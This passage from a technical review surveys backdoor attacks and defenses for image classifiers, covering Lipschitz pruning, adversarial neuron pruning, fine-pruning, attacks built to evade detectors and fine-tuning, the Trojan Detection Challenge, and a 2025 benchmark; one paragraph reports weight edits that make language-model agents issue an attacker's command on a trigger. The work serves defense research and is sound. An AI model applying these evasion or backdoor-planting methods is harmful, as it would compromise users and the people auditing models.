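To check whether high norms have anything to do with backdoors, Zheng and colleagues needed a direct measure of how a channel responds to the trigger. They defined the trigger-activated change of channel k as the average, over clean test images x, of

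‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x′)‖,

where Fₖ is the channel's output map and x′ is the same image with the trigger added. A defender can't compute this without having the trigger.

The paper plots how strongly each channel reacts to the trigger against the channel's Lipschitz bound, for 20 layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch backdoor. It describes the correlation as strong. In some layers, a few channels reacted far more to the trigger than the rest, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient, and the plots cover only one network and the simplest kind of trigger.

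A channel's response to the trigger sets a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. The trigger was a patch three pixels on a side, and changing its 27 color values from 0 to 1 moves an image by √27, or about 5.2. If this changes a channel's output by 10.4, the channel's Lipschitz constant must be at least 2. However, a channel with a high constant may respond strongly to sharp edges or fur and hardly at all to the trigger.

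Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, examined filters in networks infected by six different attacks. They removed one filter at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy on clean images and the trigger's success rate fell. Most filters that served the backdoor had larger magnitudes than clean filters whose removal reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. Many filters served both tasks, so removing them weakened the backdoor but also made the network less accurate on clean images.

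Li and colleagues also found that the backdoor filters of two advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, can be smaller, and that a penalty on large filters didn't fully remove these backdoors. But raw filter size leaves out batch normalization. In tests reported in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, pruning by the Lipschitz bound reduced LIRA's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.98% to 3.86%.

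### Results without any data

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 networks with eight kinds of backdoor. The table shows results before and after pruning.

| Trigger | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target label | 100.00% → 1.38% | 93.86% → 93.46% | 99.89% → 0.61% | 62.99% → 62.94% |
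| Patch, each class to the next | 93.89% → 1.06% | 94.60% → 93.69% | not tested | not tested |
| Patch that excites chosen neurons | 100.00% → 2.06% | 94.06% → 93.54% | 99.99% → 0.77% | 64.09% → 63.86% |
| Patch, planted without changing labels | 100.00% → 2.84% | 93.14% → 91.89% | 84.74% → 0.41% | 64.94% → 64.71% |
| Blended pattern | 99.62% → 1.90% | 94.17% → 94.07% | 99.70% → 0.74% | 63.30% → 63.12% |
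| Input-aware | 97.91% → 9.88% | 93.87% → 92.78% | 98.28% → 8.70% | 61.40% → 59.09% |
| Warping | 99.67% → 0.56% | 94.50% → 94.06% | 99.92% → 1.57% | 60.76% → 59.52% |
| Faint pattern specific to each image | not tested | not tested | 99.78% → 0.42% | 66.51% → 63.49% |
| Average | 98.72% → 2.81% | 94.03% → 93.36% | 97.47% → 1.89% | 63.43% → 62.39% |

The method uses no images, yet it worked on warps and on triggers that differ from image to image, which defeat a search for a fixed patch. It took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the fastest competing method took 12.35 seconds on a GPU.

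The competing methods each had 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, retraining on those images left an average attack success of 36.07%. Fine-pruning, which removes channels that are inactive on clean images and then retrains, left 39.29%. Comparisons with two other methods are less reliable because, for three of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, the paper reports the same accuracy and the same attack success for both methods to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

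The results for different shares of poisoned training images also seem to contain a mistake. According to the text, attack success after pruning was highest, at about 10%, for the unchanged-label attack with 1% poisoning, but the table lists this figure under 10% poisoning. The table's 1% row nearly repeats the main results, which used 10% poisoning, so the two rows are probably swapped. Either way, no attack succeeded on more than 10.04% of images after pruning.

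These were all existing attacks, designed without knowledge of the method, either to evade earlier defenses or to be hard to see. None tried to keep the channels' norms low.

### Choosing the threshold

The method prunes more channels as u decreases. In most tests, attack success dropped close to zero well before clean accuracy began to fall, so a wide range of u worked. For the blended pattern, any value from 3 to 5 worked. The range was narrowest for the attack with unchanged labels, perhaps because its channels had less extreme norms.

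The best value also depended on the network's architecture. Zheng and colleagues planted the patch backdoor in six architectures and found that values between 3 and 4 generally worked well. But the best value for VGG-16, an older architecture without shortcut connections, was about 9, which didn't work for the others.

Zheng and colleagues could find these ranges because they had test images and the trigger. A defender with only the weights can't measure accuracy or attack success, and so has to trust a default. The widely used benchmark BackdoorBench implements the method as *defense.clp*, which lets the user set the minimum, maximum and number of values of u to try, and measures the results on backdoored test data. This is useful in research, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't have that data.

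Too low a threshold can do more damage than the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues noticed that the success rate of some attacks jumped back to 100% as u approached 0. By then the method has removed so many channels that the network no longer classifies properly and may give every image the same label. Something similar seems to have happened in one CIFAR-10 test in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. After Lipschitz pruning, a network with a warping backdoor had an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10.23%, roughly what a ten-class network gets by always predicting the target label.

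### How many channels the rule can catch

The rule looks for outliers, so it can only work while the trigger's channels are rare. Suppose a layer has K channels, and m of them have a norm that is higher by the same amount h than that of the others, which are all identical. The mean lies h · m/K above the ordinary channels, so the raised channels are h · (K − m)/K above the mean. The standard deviation is h · √(m(K − m))/K. Dividing one by the other gives

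√((K − m)/m)

as the number of standard deviations by which the raised channels exceed the mean.

The number of standard deviations between a raised channel and the mean does not depend on the height h. In a layer of 64 channels, six raised channels lie 3.11 standard deviations above the mean, so with u = 3 the method prunes all of them. Seven raised channels lie only 2.85 above it, so the method prunes none of them, even if their norms are a thousand times those of the remaining channels. In general, the method prunes the raised channels only if (K − m)/m is greater than u², which for u = 3 means that m must be less than a tenth of K.

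| Channels in the layer | Most raised channels caught with u = 3 | Most raised channels caught with u = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 2 |
| 128 | 12 | 4 |
| 256 | 25 | 9 |
| 512 | 51 | 19 |

In real networks, the ordinary channels also vary, which increases the standard deviation and makes the rule less sensitive. If the raised channels have different norms, the method may prune only those with the highest. Whatever the norms, Cantelli's inequality implies that the method can prune at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) of a layer's channels. With u = 3, at least nine tenths of the channels in every layer survive. This limits both the damage to clean accuracy and the number of backdoor channels the method can remove.

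By the same inequality, no channel in a layer of 64 can be more than √63, or about 7.9, standard deviations above the mean. The method works best on VGG-16 at u = 9 rather than the default, and at that setting it can't prune anything in the first two layers, which have 64 channels each.

Neural Cleanse has a related weakness, since infected labels no longer stand out as outliers when there are too many of them. But it uses medians. In an idealized case, these tolerate outliers in nearly half of the values, while a mean and standard deviation with u = 3 tolerate them in fewer than a tenth. The good results on poisoned networks suggest that ordinary training usually puts the trigger in few enough channels, but an attacker who controls the training could try to spread it across more.

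### Equal networks with different norms

The bound also depends on how a network divides its amplification between layers. Because max(0, cz) equals c · max(0, z) for any positive c, a network that computes 2 · max(0, 6x) gives the same output as one that computes 12 · max(0, x). But the channel's norm is 6 in the first network and 1 in the second. If the other channels in its layer all have a norm of 1, the channel stands out only in the first network.

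The amplification is now in the next layer, whose weights are six times as large. But the rule compares channels only within a layer, so if all the channels in the next layer use the signal to a similar extent, their norms rise together and none becomes an outlier. Batch normalization doesn't prevent this rescaling, because γ and β can be scaled by the same factor. The method can therefore give quite different results on two networks with the same clean accuracy and attack success.

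Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages very uneven scaling. Li and colleagues state that their method, which also relies on the size of filters, assumes the network was trained with such a penalty, but a supply-chain attacker can train without one.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

A year before Zheng and colleagues, Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, measured how strongly disturbing a neuron changes the network's output, regardless of what activates that neuron. This requires running the network, so the defender needs some clean images.

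The disturbance multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its constant by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are each between −0.4 and 0.4. An optimizer chooses these numbers to maximize the network's errors on clean images. For example, suppose a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 1.0 on a clean image and its constant is −1.2. The sum is −0.2, so the neuron outputs 0. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the constant by 40% gives 1.4 − 0.72, so the neuron outputs 0.68. A neuron that detects the trigger and outputs 0 on clean images can therefore activate without the trigger.

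Wu and Wang compared a clean ResNet-18 with two backdoored ones. Under disturbances of the same size, the backdoored networks always made more mistakes than the clean one, and most of those mistakes were predictions of the target label.

To repair a network, the method gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then looks for the mask m that minimizes

0.2 · (error of the masked network) + 0.8 · (error of the masked network under the worst disturbance),

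where both errors refer to clean images. The defender prunes neurons whose mask value ends up below 0.2. In networks with batch normalization, both the disturbance and the mask act on γ and β, because the normalization would otherwise undo a change to the weights.

With 500 clean images, adversarial neuron pruning took about four minutes to reduce the average success of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.59% to 1.15%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points. Its settings also need care. With a disturbance limit of 0.4, using ten steps instead of one to search for the worst disturbance raised the remaining success of a blended trigger from 0.46% to 31.34%, because so many neurons became sensitive that the method could no longer pick out the ones responsible for the backdoor.

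This approach isn't affected by how a network divides its amplification between layers. Multiplying a neuron's weights and constant by six and dividing the next layer's weights by six doesn't alter the effect of a 40% change on the output, but it makes the neuron's Lipschitz bound six times as large.

The result also depends on which layer is pruned. In one small digit classifier, Wu and Wang cut the attack success rate to 0.43% by pruning two neurons in the second layer. Pruning 150 neurons in a later layer left the rate at 4.42% and reduced accuracy by several points. The backdoor was concentrated in a few neurons in the second layer but spread across many in the later one, so it is much harder to remove with a method that examines the wrong layer or the wrong half of the backdoor's path.

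### Estimating the trigger's effect from clean images

Several later methods use a small set of clean images to identify the backdoor more precisely. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) trains a mask that removes the backdoor and checks that it has found the right parameters by training the mask's inverse to preserve the backdoor. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) needs only 0.1% of the training data. It widens the gap between the backdoor label's score and the other labels' scores, then prunes channels.

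*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* argues that existing pruning methods often fail because their rankings of neurons agree poorly with the actual trigger-activated change. It estimates this change in the last set of features before the classification layer, where the trigger's effects combine, instead of scoring channels in every layer.

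For each label k, the method looks for the shortest vector s that, when added to the features of any clean image, makes the network choose k. If rᵢ stands for the features of image i and vⱼ for the classification weights of label j, s must satisfy

(vₖ − vⱼ) · (s + rᵢ) ≥ 0

for every image i and every other label j, leaving aside the small constants in the last layer. This is Neural Cleanse's search moved to the end of the network. The classification layer is linear, so the problem has a single best solution and the search can't get stuck in a poor one.

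A label with an unusually short vector is the likely target. On CIFAR-10, the vectors for the target labels of six backdoored networks were between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the mean, where the maximum possible with ten labels is three. The method then retrains the network so that adding the vector no longer changes the prediction. Retraining with 5% of the training data reduced the average attack success rate from 99.71% to 2.43%.

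The amount of clean data also affects comparisons between methods. *TARE* (2026) kept the network, the backdoor and the defense (fine-pruning) fixed and changed only the number of clean images available to the defender. The reported drop in accuracy varied by four percentage points. A method that needs no data can therefore look better or worse depending on how much clean data the methods it is compared with can use.

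### Data-free repair since 2022

In *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on channel-Lipschitzness pruning, found another way to rank neurons without real images. They feed the network random noise with random labels and train it for a few steps to get those labels wrong. The neurons whose weights change most also tend to change most when the network unlearns real triggered images, so the method prunes them. This correlation is empirical, and no bound or theorem supports it.

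Pruning alone reduced attack success to below 5% in four CIFAR-10 networks, but clean accuracy fell to between 40.58% and 84.98%. Lin and colleagues therefore combine the pruned network with the original one. They match the neurons of the two networks by weight similarity, so that useful functions move into the pruned positions, and then average the weights. Clean accuracy in the four networks recovered to between 85.27% and 92.01%, while attack success stayed below 10%. Averaging without the matching step restored much of the backdoor.

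They counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate fell below 20% and clean accuracy dropped by less than ten percentage points. Their method succeeded in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, while Lipschitz pruning succeeded in only two. On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz pruning left an average attack success rate of 75.02%, compared with 2.81% in the original paper.

Network design may explain part of this gap. Lin and colleagues used a variant of ResNet-18 that places batch normalization before each convolution instead of after it, which makes the two steps harder to merge. The threshold may also matter, since Lipschitz pruning hardly changed clean accuracy or attack success in several of their networks, which suggests that it removed little of importance. Later retests have also given mixed results.

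*Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao et al., 2025) stays closest to the original idea but doesn't remove whole channels. A layer's weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each of which picks up one pattern in the input and passes it on with a strength called its singular value. The spectral norm is the largest singular value. The method scales down only the components whose singular values are more than four standard deviations above the layer's mean.

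In a network with a warping backdoor, this brought the activity caused by triggered images close to that of clean images, which hardly changed. Phan and colleagues then retrain the network on 5,120 artificial images, generated to match the statistics stored in its batch normalization layers. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell to 2.18%, with a clean accuracy of 91.82%. Lipschitz pruning reduced attack success nearly as much, to 2.35%, but lowered clean accuracy from 93.74% to 89.33%. The difference in clean accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, where Lipschitz pruning reduced the average from 70.05% to 51.37% and the newer method reduced it to 67.06%.

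*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) introduces PRISM, which uses a separate model that processes both images and text to check the classifier's answers as they are produced, instead of looking for the backdoor in the weights. On CIFAR-10, PRISM kept attack success below 15% for all 11 attacks tested. Lipschitz pruning failed completely against two attacks that change only the labels of training images. PRISM needs no training data, but the defender has to run a second model and trust that nobody has tampered with it.

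Phan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew their method. After each round of training, this attacker scaled down the strongest components so that the backdoor would have to work without them. The defense still reduced attack success to between 1.64% and 3.79%. But an attacker can also penalize large singular values during training, which Phan and colleagues didn't test. They argue that an attacker can't control singular values directly because they aren't differentiable, but a singular value is differentiable if it is positive and distinct from the others.

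## Attacks that spread the trigger's effect across the network

Artificial brain stimulation and Lipschitz pruning both look for single units that stand out, so an attacker can try to build a backdoor without such units. Suppose a trigger has to raise the target label's score by 10. If a later layer adds up the channels' outputs, one channel can rise by 10 or a hundred channels can rise by 0.1 each.

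A test of single channels measures a rise of 10 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. If each channel's output varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.5, a rise of 0.1 is easy to miss. Brain stimulation would have to raise one of the hundred channels by a hundred times as much as the trigger does, probably to a level no image can produce. The outlier rule in Lipschitz pruning also fails, because with u = 3 it can remove at most 51 channels from a layer of 512.

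Spreading the effect doesn't reduce the network's overall amplification, though. If the trigger moves the image by a distance of 1, the channel in the first network amplifies this by 10 and the next layer passes it on unchanged. In the second network, the hundred small rises together have a length of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, and the step that adds them up has a spectral norm of √100 = 10. The total amplification is 10 in both networks, but in the second it comes from combining the channels rather than from any one of them.

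Few published attacks are as simple as this example. Some hide the backdoor among neurons the network needs for its normal task, and others make the backdoor hard to remove even when the defender knows it is there.

### Sharing neurons with ordinary images

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) begins with a defense that assumes a backdoor uses neurons that are idle on clean images, as Gu and colleagues had observed. The defender records each neuron's average activation on clean images, then prunes neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active. When pruning was allowed to lower accuracy by at most four percentage points, it reduced attack success from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition network whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses. Attack success fell from 77% to 13% for spoken digits with added noise, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs with a Post-it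 note.

The pruning-aware attack targets defenders who prune the least active neurons first. It makes the network process clean and triggered inputs with the same small set of neurons and leaves the rest idle as decoys, so the defender removes only decoys at first. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed inactive for both kinds of image. By the time pruning weakened the backdoor in this network, clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. For the spoken digits, bringing attack success down to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for a backdoor not designed to resist pruning.

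This attack concentrates the backdoor instead of spreading it. It works because the strength of a neuron's response can indicate the trigger's presence. For example, if a neuron outputs between 1 and 3 on clean images and 8 on triggered ones, its average on clean images looks normal. Artificial brain stimulation, which varies a neuron's activation, might still find it, but that method didn't exist yet.

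The attacker needs full control of training. Clean accuracy hardly changed in the face and speech networks. In the traffic-sign network, clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.0%, and attack success fell from 99.1% to 89.9%.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg responded with fine-tuning, or training the network further on clean images. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor because it doesn't change neurons that stay idle on all of those images. It can change a backdoor's neurons if clean images also activate them. Their full defense, fine-pruning, first removes the idle neurons and then fine-tunes the rest. The table shows attack success rates.

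| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign backdoor had no target label, so any mistake on a triggered image counted as a success, and the remaining success rates of 29% and 37% overstate the backdoor's remaining effect. The idle-neuron explanation doesn't fit every result, since fine-tuning alone removed even the ordinary backdoor from the face network.

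The pruning-aware attack was designed to defeat pruning, not fine-pruning. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg wrote that a better attacker would need weights from which further training on clean images leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They could not rule out that such weights exist.

### Making triggered images look clean inside the network

Several defenses assume that triggered and clean images produce visibly different activations. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained backdoored networks to avoid such differences. They trained a second network to distinguish triggered images from clean ones by their activations, and penalized the classifier when the second network succeeded.

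The attack was tested on two defenses that filter training data. Spectral signatures takes all images with the same label, finds the direction in which their activations vary most, and discards the images whose activations lie furthest along it. Activation clustering divides the images into two groups and discards the suspicious one. In both cases, the defender then trains a new network on the remaining images.

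Both filters worked almost perfectly against an ordinary backdoor in two architectures and two datasets, and the retrained networks had attack success rates between 0% and 1.9%. With the new attack, spectral signatures missed between 47% and 69% of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate after retraining was between 89.9% and 97.3%. With activation clustering, the attack success rate after retraining was between 74.3% and 96.2%, even though Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender always discarded the right group.

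These results depend on the attacker having trained the network that produced the activations. The filters are meant for a defender who has the training data and trains a network on it. A defender who trained a new network on the same images would presumably see the usual differences in its activations. The attack is more relevant to a buyer who receives only the finished network.

Such a buyer might use the pruning step of Neural Cleanse, which removes neurons in order of how much the trigger changes their average activation, largest change first. Tan and Shokri designed a second attack to defeat this ranking by shrinking the activity of the backdoor's neurons. If the trigger raises a neuron's average activation from 1 to 9, the difference is 8, but scaling the neuron's output down a thousandfold and compensating in the next layer reduces the difference to 0.008. In a traffic-sign network,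 pruning had removed the ordinary backdoor and lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. Against the new version, it removed ordinary neurons first, so accuracy collapsed while attack success rose.

The general attack was less resistant to pruning. In a CIFAR-10 network, the defender could still remove the backdoor completely, but doing so reduced accuracy to about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Tan and Shokri left out two of their four combinations of architecture and dataset because pruning had failed on them even against the ordinary backdoor. So the evidence against this defense comes from one network for each version of the attack.

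They also gave the pruning step the attacker's real trigger and didn't test whether Neural Cleanse would detect the backdoor. Neural Cleanse searches using only the images and the network's outputs, so hiding differences between activations might not affect it, and the trigger was the familiar white square. Brain stimulation may also be harder to evade, since it detected all the networks that Liu, Lee and colleagues had trained with similar penalties.

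### Editing the weights directly

Handcrafted backdoors violate the assumption that a backdoor comes from training on poisoned data. Hong and colleagues changed the weights of trained networks so that a few little-used neurons responded to the trigger and raised the target label's score. Across four datasets and four architectures, the triggers worked on at least 96% of images, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. The attacker needs to be able to change the weights but not the training data. On small CIFAR-10 networks, the attack reached a 100% success rate with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 training images for a comparable result.

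They evaded Neural Cleanse in two ways without spreading the trigger's effect across the network. The first was to enlarge the trigger. On digit classifiers, a trigger larger than 12 by 12 pixels reduced the detection rate to 10% and still worked on more than 98% of images. A 12 by 12 square covers about 18% of a digit image, and Wang and colleagues had also found that detection stopped working at that size. The second was to make the backdoor slightly unreliable. When an 8 by 8 pixel trigger worked on only 93% of images, the detection rate was zero, because Neural Cleanse requires a trigger to work on 99%. An attacker who needs the trigger only once or twice may accept the lower success rate.

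Fine-tuning had little effect on either kind of backdoor. Afterward, handcrafted backdoors had success rates of 88% to 100%, and poisoned ones had rates of 82% to 100%. Fine-pruning, with a loss of five percentage points in clean accuracy, left handcrafted backdoors with success rates of 81% to 96%. Handcrafting did better than poisoning on photographs of house numbers, by 9 to 27 percentage points, but worse on CIFAR-10, by 5 to 17. Fine-pruning left the poisoned CIFAR-10 backdoors with success rates of 93% to 98%, even though they weren't designed to resist it, so its good results in 2018 don't carry over to every network.

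To avoid leaving obvious traces, Hong and colleagues kept every edited filter weight below the largest weight already in its layer, and the edited networks were hard to identify with a statistical check of the weights. But a filter can have an unusually large norm even if none of its weights is unusually large. If the 576 weights of a filter are typically about 0.02 in size, its norm is at most about 0.48. If all of them equal 0.2, which may be no more than the largest weight in the layer, its norm is 4.8. Checking individual weights is therefore a weaker test than checking norms, as Lipschitz pruning does.

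Editing weights now works on much larger models too. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) changed fewer than ten neurons in language models that act as agents, carrying out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. In one model, the trigger produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases. This method concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons instead of spreading it, and the edits can be detected. A detector that had no clean version for comparison flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the unedited ones, so most of its alarms would be false if such backdoors were rare.

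### Smooth in the image or flat in the weights

Researchers call a backdoored network smooth in two senses. The first is that its output changes little when the image changes, which a small Lipschitz constant guarantees. The second, usually called flatness, is that the loss (the average error that training tries to reduce) changes little when the weights change.

A network can be sensitive to changes in its input but not to changes in its weights, or the reverse. For example, a single neuron that computes w · x, with weight w = 10 and input x = 0.1, outputs 1. Changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by 0.1, but changing the weight by 0.01 changes it by only 0.001. With w = 0.1 and x = 10, the output is still 1, but these two effects are swapped.

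Smoothness in the image affects trigger reconstruction and Lipschitz pruning in opposite ways. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a trigger must change before it stops working. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, backdoors that tolerated larger changes were easier for Neural Cleanse to detect, and this tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in its detection score. If a trigger works only when it is almost exact, a gradient-based search needs more starting points and smaller steps to find it.

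Zhu and colleagues therefore made the output steeper around the trigger. They only needed to poison the training data, not control the training, and the resulting backdoors evaded Neural Cleanse and several of its successors. In their own tests, the change didn't make backdoors easier to detect from the weights, although a steeper output means a larger Lipschitz constant near the trigger, which in principle gives methods that look for sensitive channels more to find. If the trigger has to be too exact, a defense that adds noise during training can disable it, and a sticker photographed in changing light would probably be unreliable too.

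Flatness matters for defenses that change the weights, above all fine-tuning. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, broke the assumption that a network forgets its trigger when a defender trains it further on clean images. Close to a solution where the loss on triggered images is at a minimum, moving the weights by a distance d raises that loss by at most about

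½ · λ · d²,

where λ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.5, the loss rises by at most about 12.5 when λ is 100, but by at most about 0.0125 when λ is 0.1. A backdoor in a flat region can therefore survive the same amount of fine-tuning that would erase it in a sharply curved one. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it doesn't promise that the backdoor will survive longer or more aggressive training.

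Pham and colleagues trained networks to reach a flat region and also simulated the defender's fine-tuning during training. For the patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, four kinds of fine-tuning had reduced attack success to between 1.2% and 14.1%. With the new training, it stayed at 100% in all four cases, and clean accuracy before fine-tuning was no lower than usual. Results for traffic signs were similar, with success rates above 98%. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had been unable to rule out weights of this kind.

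The attack needed both flatness and rehearsal to survive all four kinds of fine-tuning. When Pham and colleagues used flatness without rehearsal, three of the four kinds reduced attack success to between 0.7% and 28.6%. When they used rehearsal without flatness, the fourth kind, which itself searches for flat regions, reduced it to between 2.8% and 13.6%.

The attack was weaker on a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where its success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 36% to 100%. The defender had only about 500 images there, and fine-tuning lowered the clean accuracy of networks with ordinary backdoors from about 89% to between 37% and 75%, so few defenders would have accepted the repair.

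The attacker again needs full control of training, and nearly all the tests concern fine-tuning. In a smaller test, the backdoors were also generally harder to remove by pruning filters in the last layers. Flatness might weaken adversarial neuron pruning too, since that method relies on backdoored networks making more mistakes when it perturbs their weights. Flatness gives no obvious protection against Neural Cleanse, which changes only the image, not the weights.

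### A contest between attackers and detectors

Researchers who design an attack usually also choose the defenses they test it against. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 separated these roles ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a track in which each team submitted 200 backdoored digit classifiers. The organizers specified the triggers and target labels, and every trigger had to work on more than 97% of images.

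Three detectors then tried to distinguish the submitted networks from clean ones. Each detector's score was its chance of ranking a backdoored network above a clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Each team was judged by the highest of the three scores, and lower was better. The highest score was 94.1% on ordinary backdoors and 73.9% on the organizers' own attempt at evasive ones. On the three winning teams' networks, it was 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%.

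The scoring rules were flawed because they rewarded teams for pushing detectors' scores below 50%, even though a defender can make a detector that is wrong more often than chance useful by reversing its outputs. The flaw affected two simple detectors. The third, which learns to recognize backdoored networks from their outputs on specially chosen inputs, dropped to chance level even though the organizers had trained it on the submitted networks.

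The attackers also had plenty of feedback. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) page, teams could submit networks five times a day during a validation phase that began three months before the final test. An attacker who wants to evade a public detector can likewise test networks against it repeatedly.

In the final round, the organizers used the method of the team that had scored 52.6% to train 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Neural Cleanse scored 60.3% on these networks and artificial brain stimulation scored 49.0%. But the best three of the contestants' new detectors scored 100%, 100% and 99.7%.

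Both results favored the side that had adapted to the other's known methods, first the attackers and then the designers of the new detectors. This fits the view of Hong and colleagues, who believe that no defense can stop every backdoor, but that for any given backdoored network some defense can detect it. They support this by analogy with finding malicious code in compiled programs and do not prove it.

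*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) models backdoor attack and detection as a repeated game in which the attacker retrains the backdoored network and the detector recalibrates, and proves that the attacker eventually succeeds. The proof covers only detectors that judge a network by its outputs, but some of the best detectors in the contest examine the weights.

The contest was also small. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports at most 18 teams in the detection track, and the evasive networks had only five layers. A larger network gives an attacker more room to hide a backdoor, but it may also give a detector more weights to learn from.

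### Testing many neurons together

Testing every group of neurons by stimulation takes far too long, but a defender can look at a whole layer at once. In the example with a hundred channels, the trigger raises each channel by 0.1, a fifth of its standard deviation of 0.5. If the channels vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 = 5, and the trigger raises the sum by 10, or two standard deviations. If the defender doesn't know which channels to add and sums all 512 in the layer, the rise is still 0.9 standard deviations. Summing fails if some channels rise and others fall, because the changes cancel out. A defender without the trigger can't measure these changes, but traces of the backdoor in the weights may add up in the same way.

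The contest provides some evidence that backdoors leave detectable traces in a network's weights. One team summarized each layer's weights with a few simple statistics, trained a basic classifier on them, and won the main detection track with a score of 99.98%. Another treated the weights as one long sequence and was one of two teams to score 100% in the final round. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights.

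These detectors have to learn from many networks known to be clean or backdoored. In the main track, contestants received labeled networks of the same kinds as those in the test. Someone who has downloaded a single model would have to train such a collection first and guess how the attacker built the backdoor. The contest doesn't show how well the detectors work when that guess is wrong.

To remove a backdoor spread across the network, a defender can try changing all the neurons a little instead of deleting a few. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* suggests this is why fine-tuning defenses did better than pruning in its tests. The flatness-aware attack counters this kind of repair, so a defender can't rely on fine-tuning alone either.

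Combining detectors is attractive because some ways of evading one make the backdoor easier for another to find. A trigger that must be almost exact to work is harder for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct, but it tends to make the network more sensitive. Shrinking the activity of the backdoor's neurons doesn't hide a small trigger. Most winning contest entries used different methods for different datasets and architectures, which isn't the same as running several detectors on one network. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also covers experiments on combining detectors for practical use.

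Combining detectors can raise the false alarm rate. If two independent detectors each flag 5% of clean networks, and the defender rejects any network flagged by either, 9.75% of clean networks are rejected. With five such detectors, the rate rises to 22.6%. Rejecting only networks that all the detectors flag would nearly eliminate false alarms, but an attacker would then have to evade only one detector.

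## A 2025 test of thirteen attacks against seventeen defenses

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues tested twelve published attacks against seventeen defenses. They then built a thirteenth attack, Grond, to withstand the defenses that had stopped the others.

The researchers assumed a supply-chain attacker, although some of the twelve attacks need only poisoned data. The main tests used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned. Further tests used traffic signs and ImageNet200, a set of 200 randomly chosen classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet. The ImageNet200 tests used a newer architecture, InceptionNeXt.

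Nine of the defenses repair a network, four by pruning and five by fine-tuning. Five others search for triggers: Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF. Two check incoming images, and one looks for poisoned images during training. Most had 1% of the training data (500 images for CIFAR-10). Fine-pruning and BTI-DBF had 5%, and Lipschitz pruning had none.

Xu, Liu and colleagues applied all nine repair methods to all thirteen attacks on CIFAR-10, but they report trigger-search results only for Grond.

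### Twelve attacks and nine repairs

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before any repair and after two of the nine repairs. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network on clean images toward a flat region of the loss, which tends to shrink unusually large weights. The last column gives the number of repairs after which the trigger still worked on more than 60% of images, the study's cutoff for a successful attack.

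| Attack | Trigger | No defense | Lipschitz pruning | FT-SAM | Repairs survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 100% | 49.02% | 2.84% | 2 |
| Blend | blended noise | 100% | 0.54% | 1.73% | 4 |
| WaNet | warping | 99.37% | 2.12% | 1.03% | 0 |
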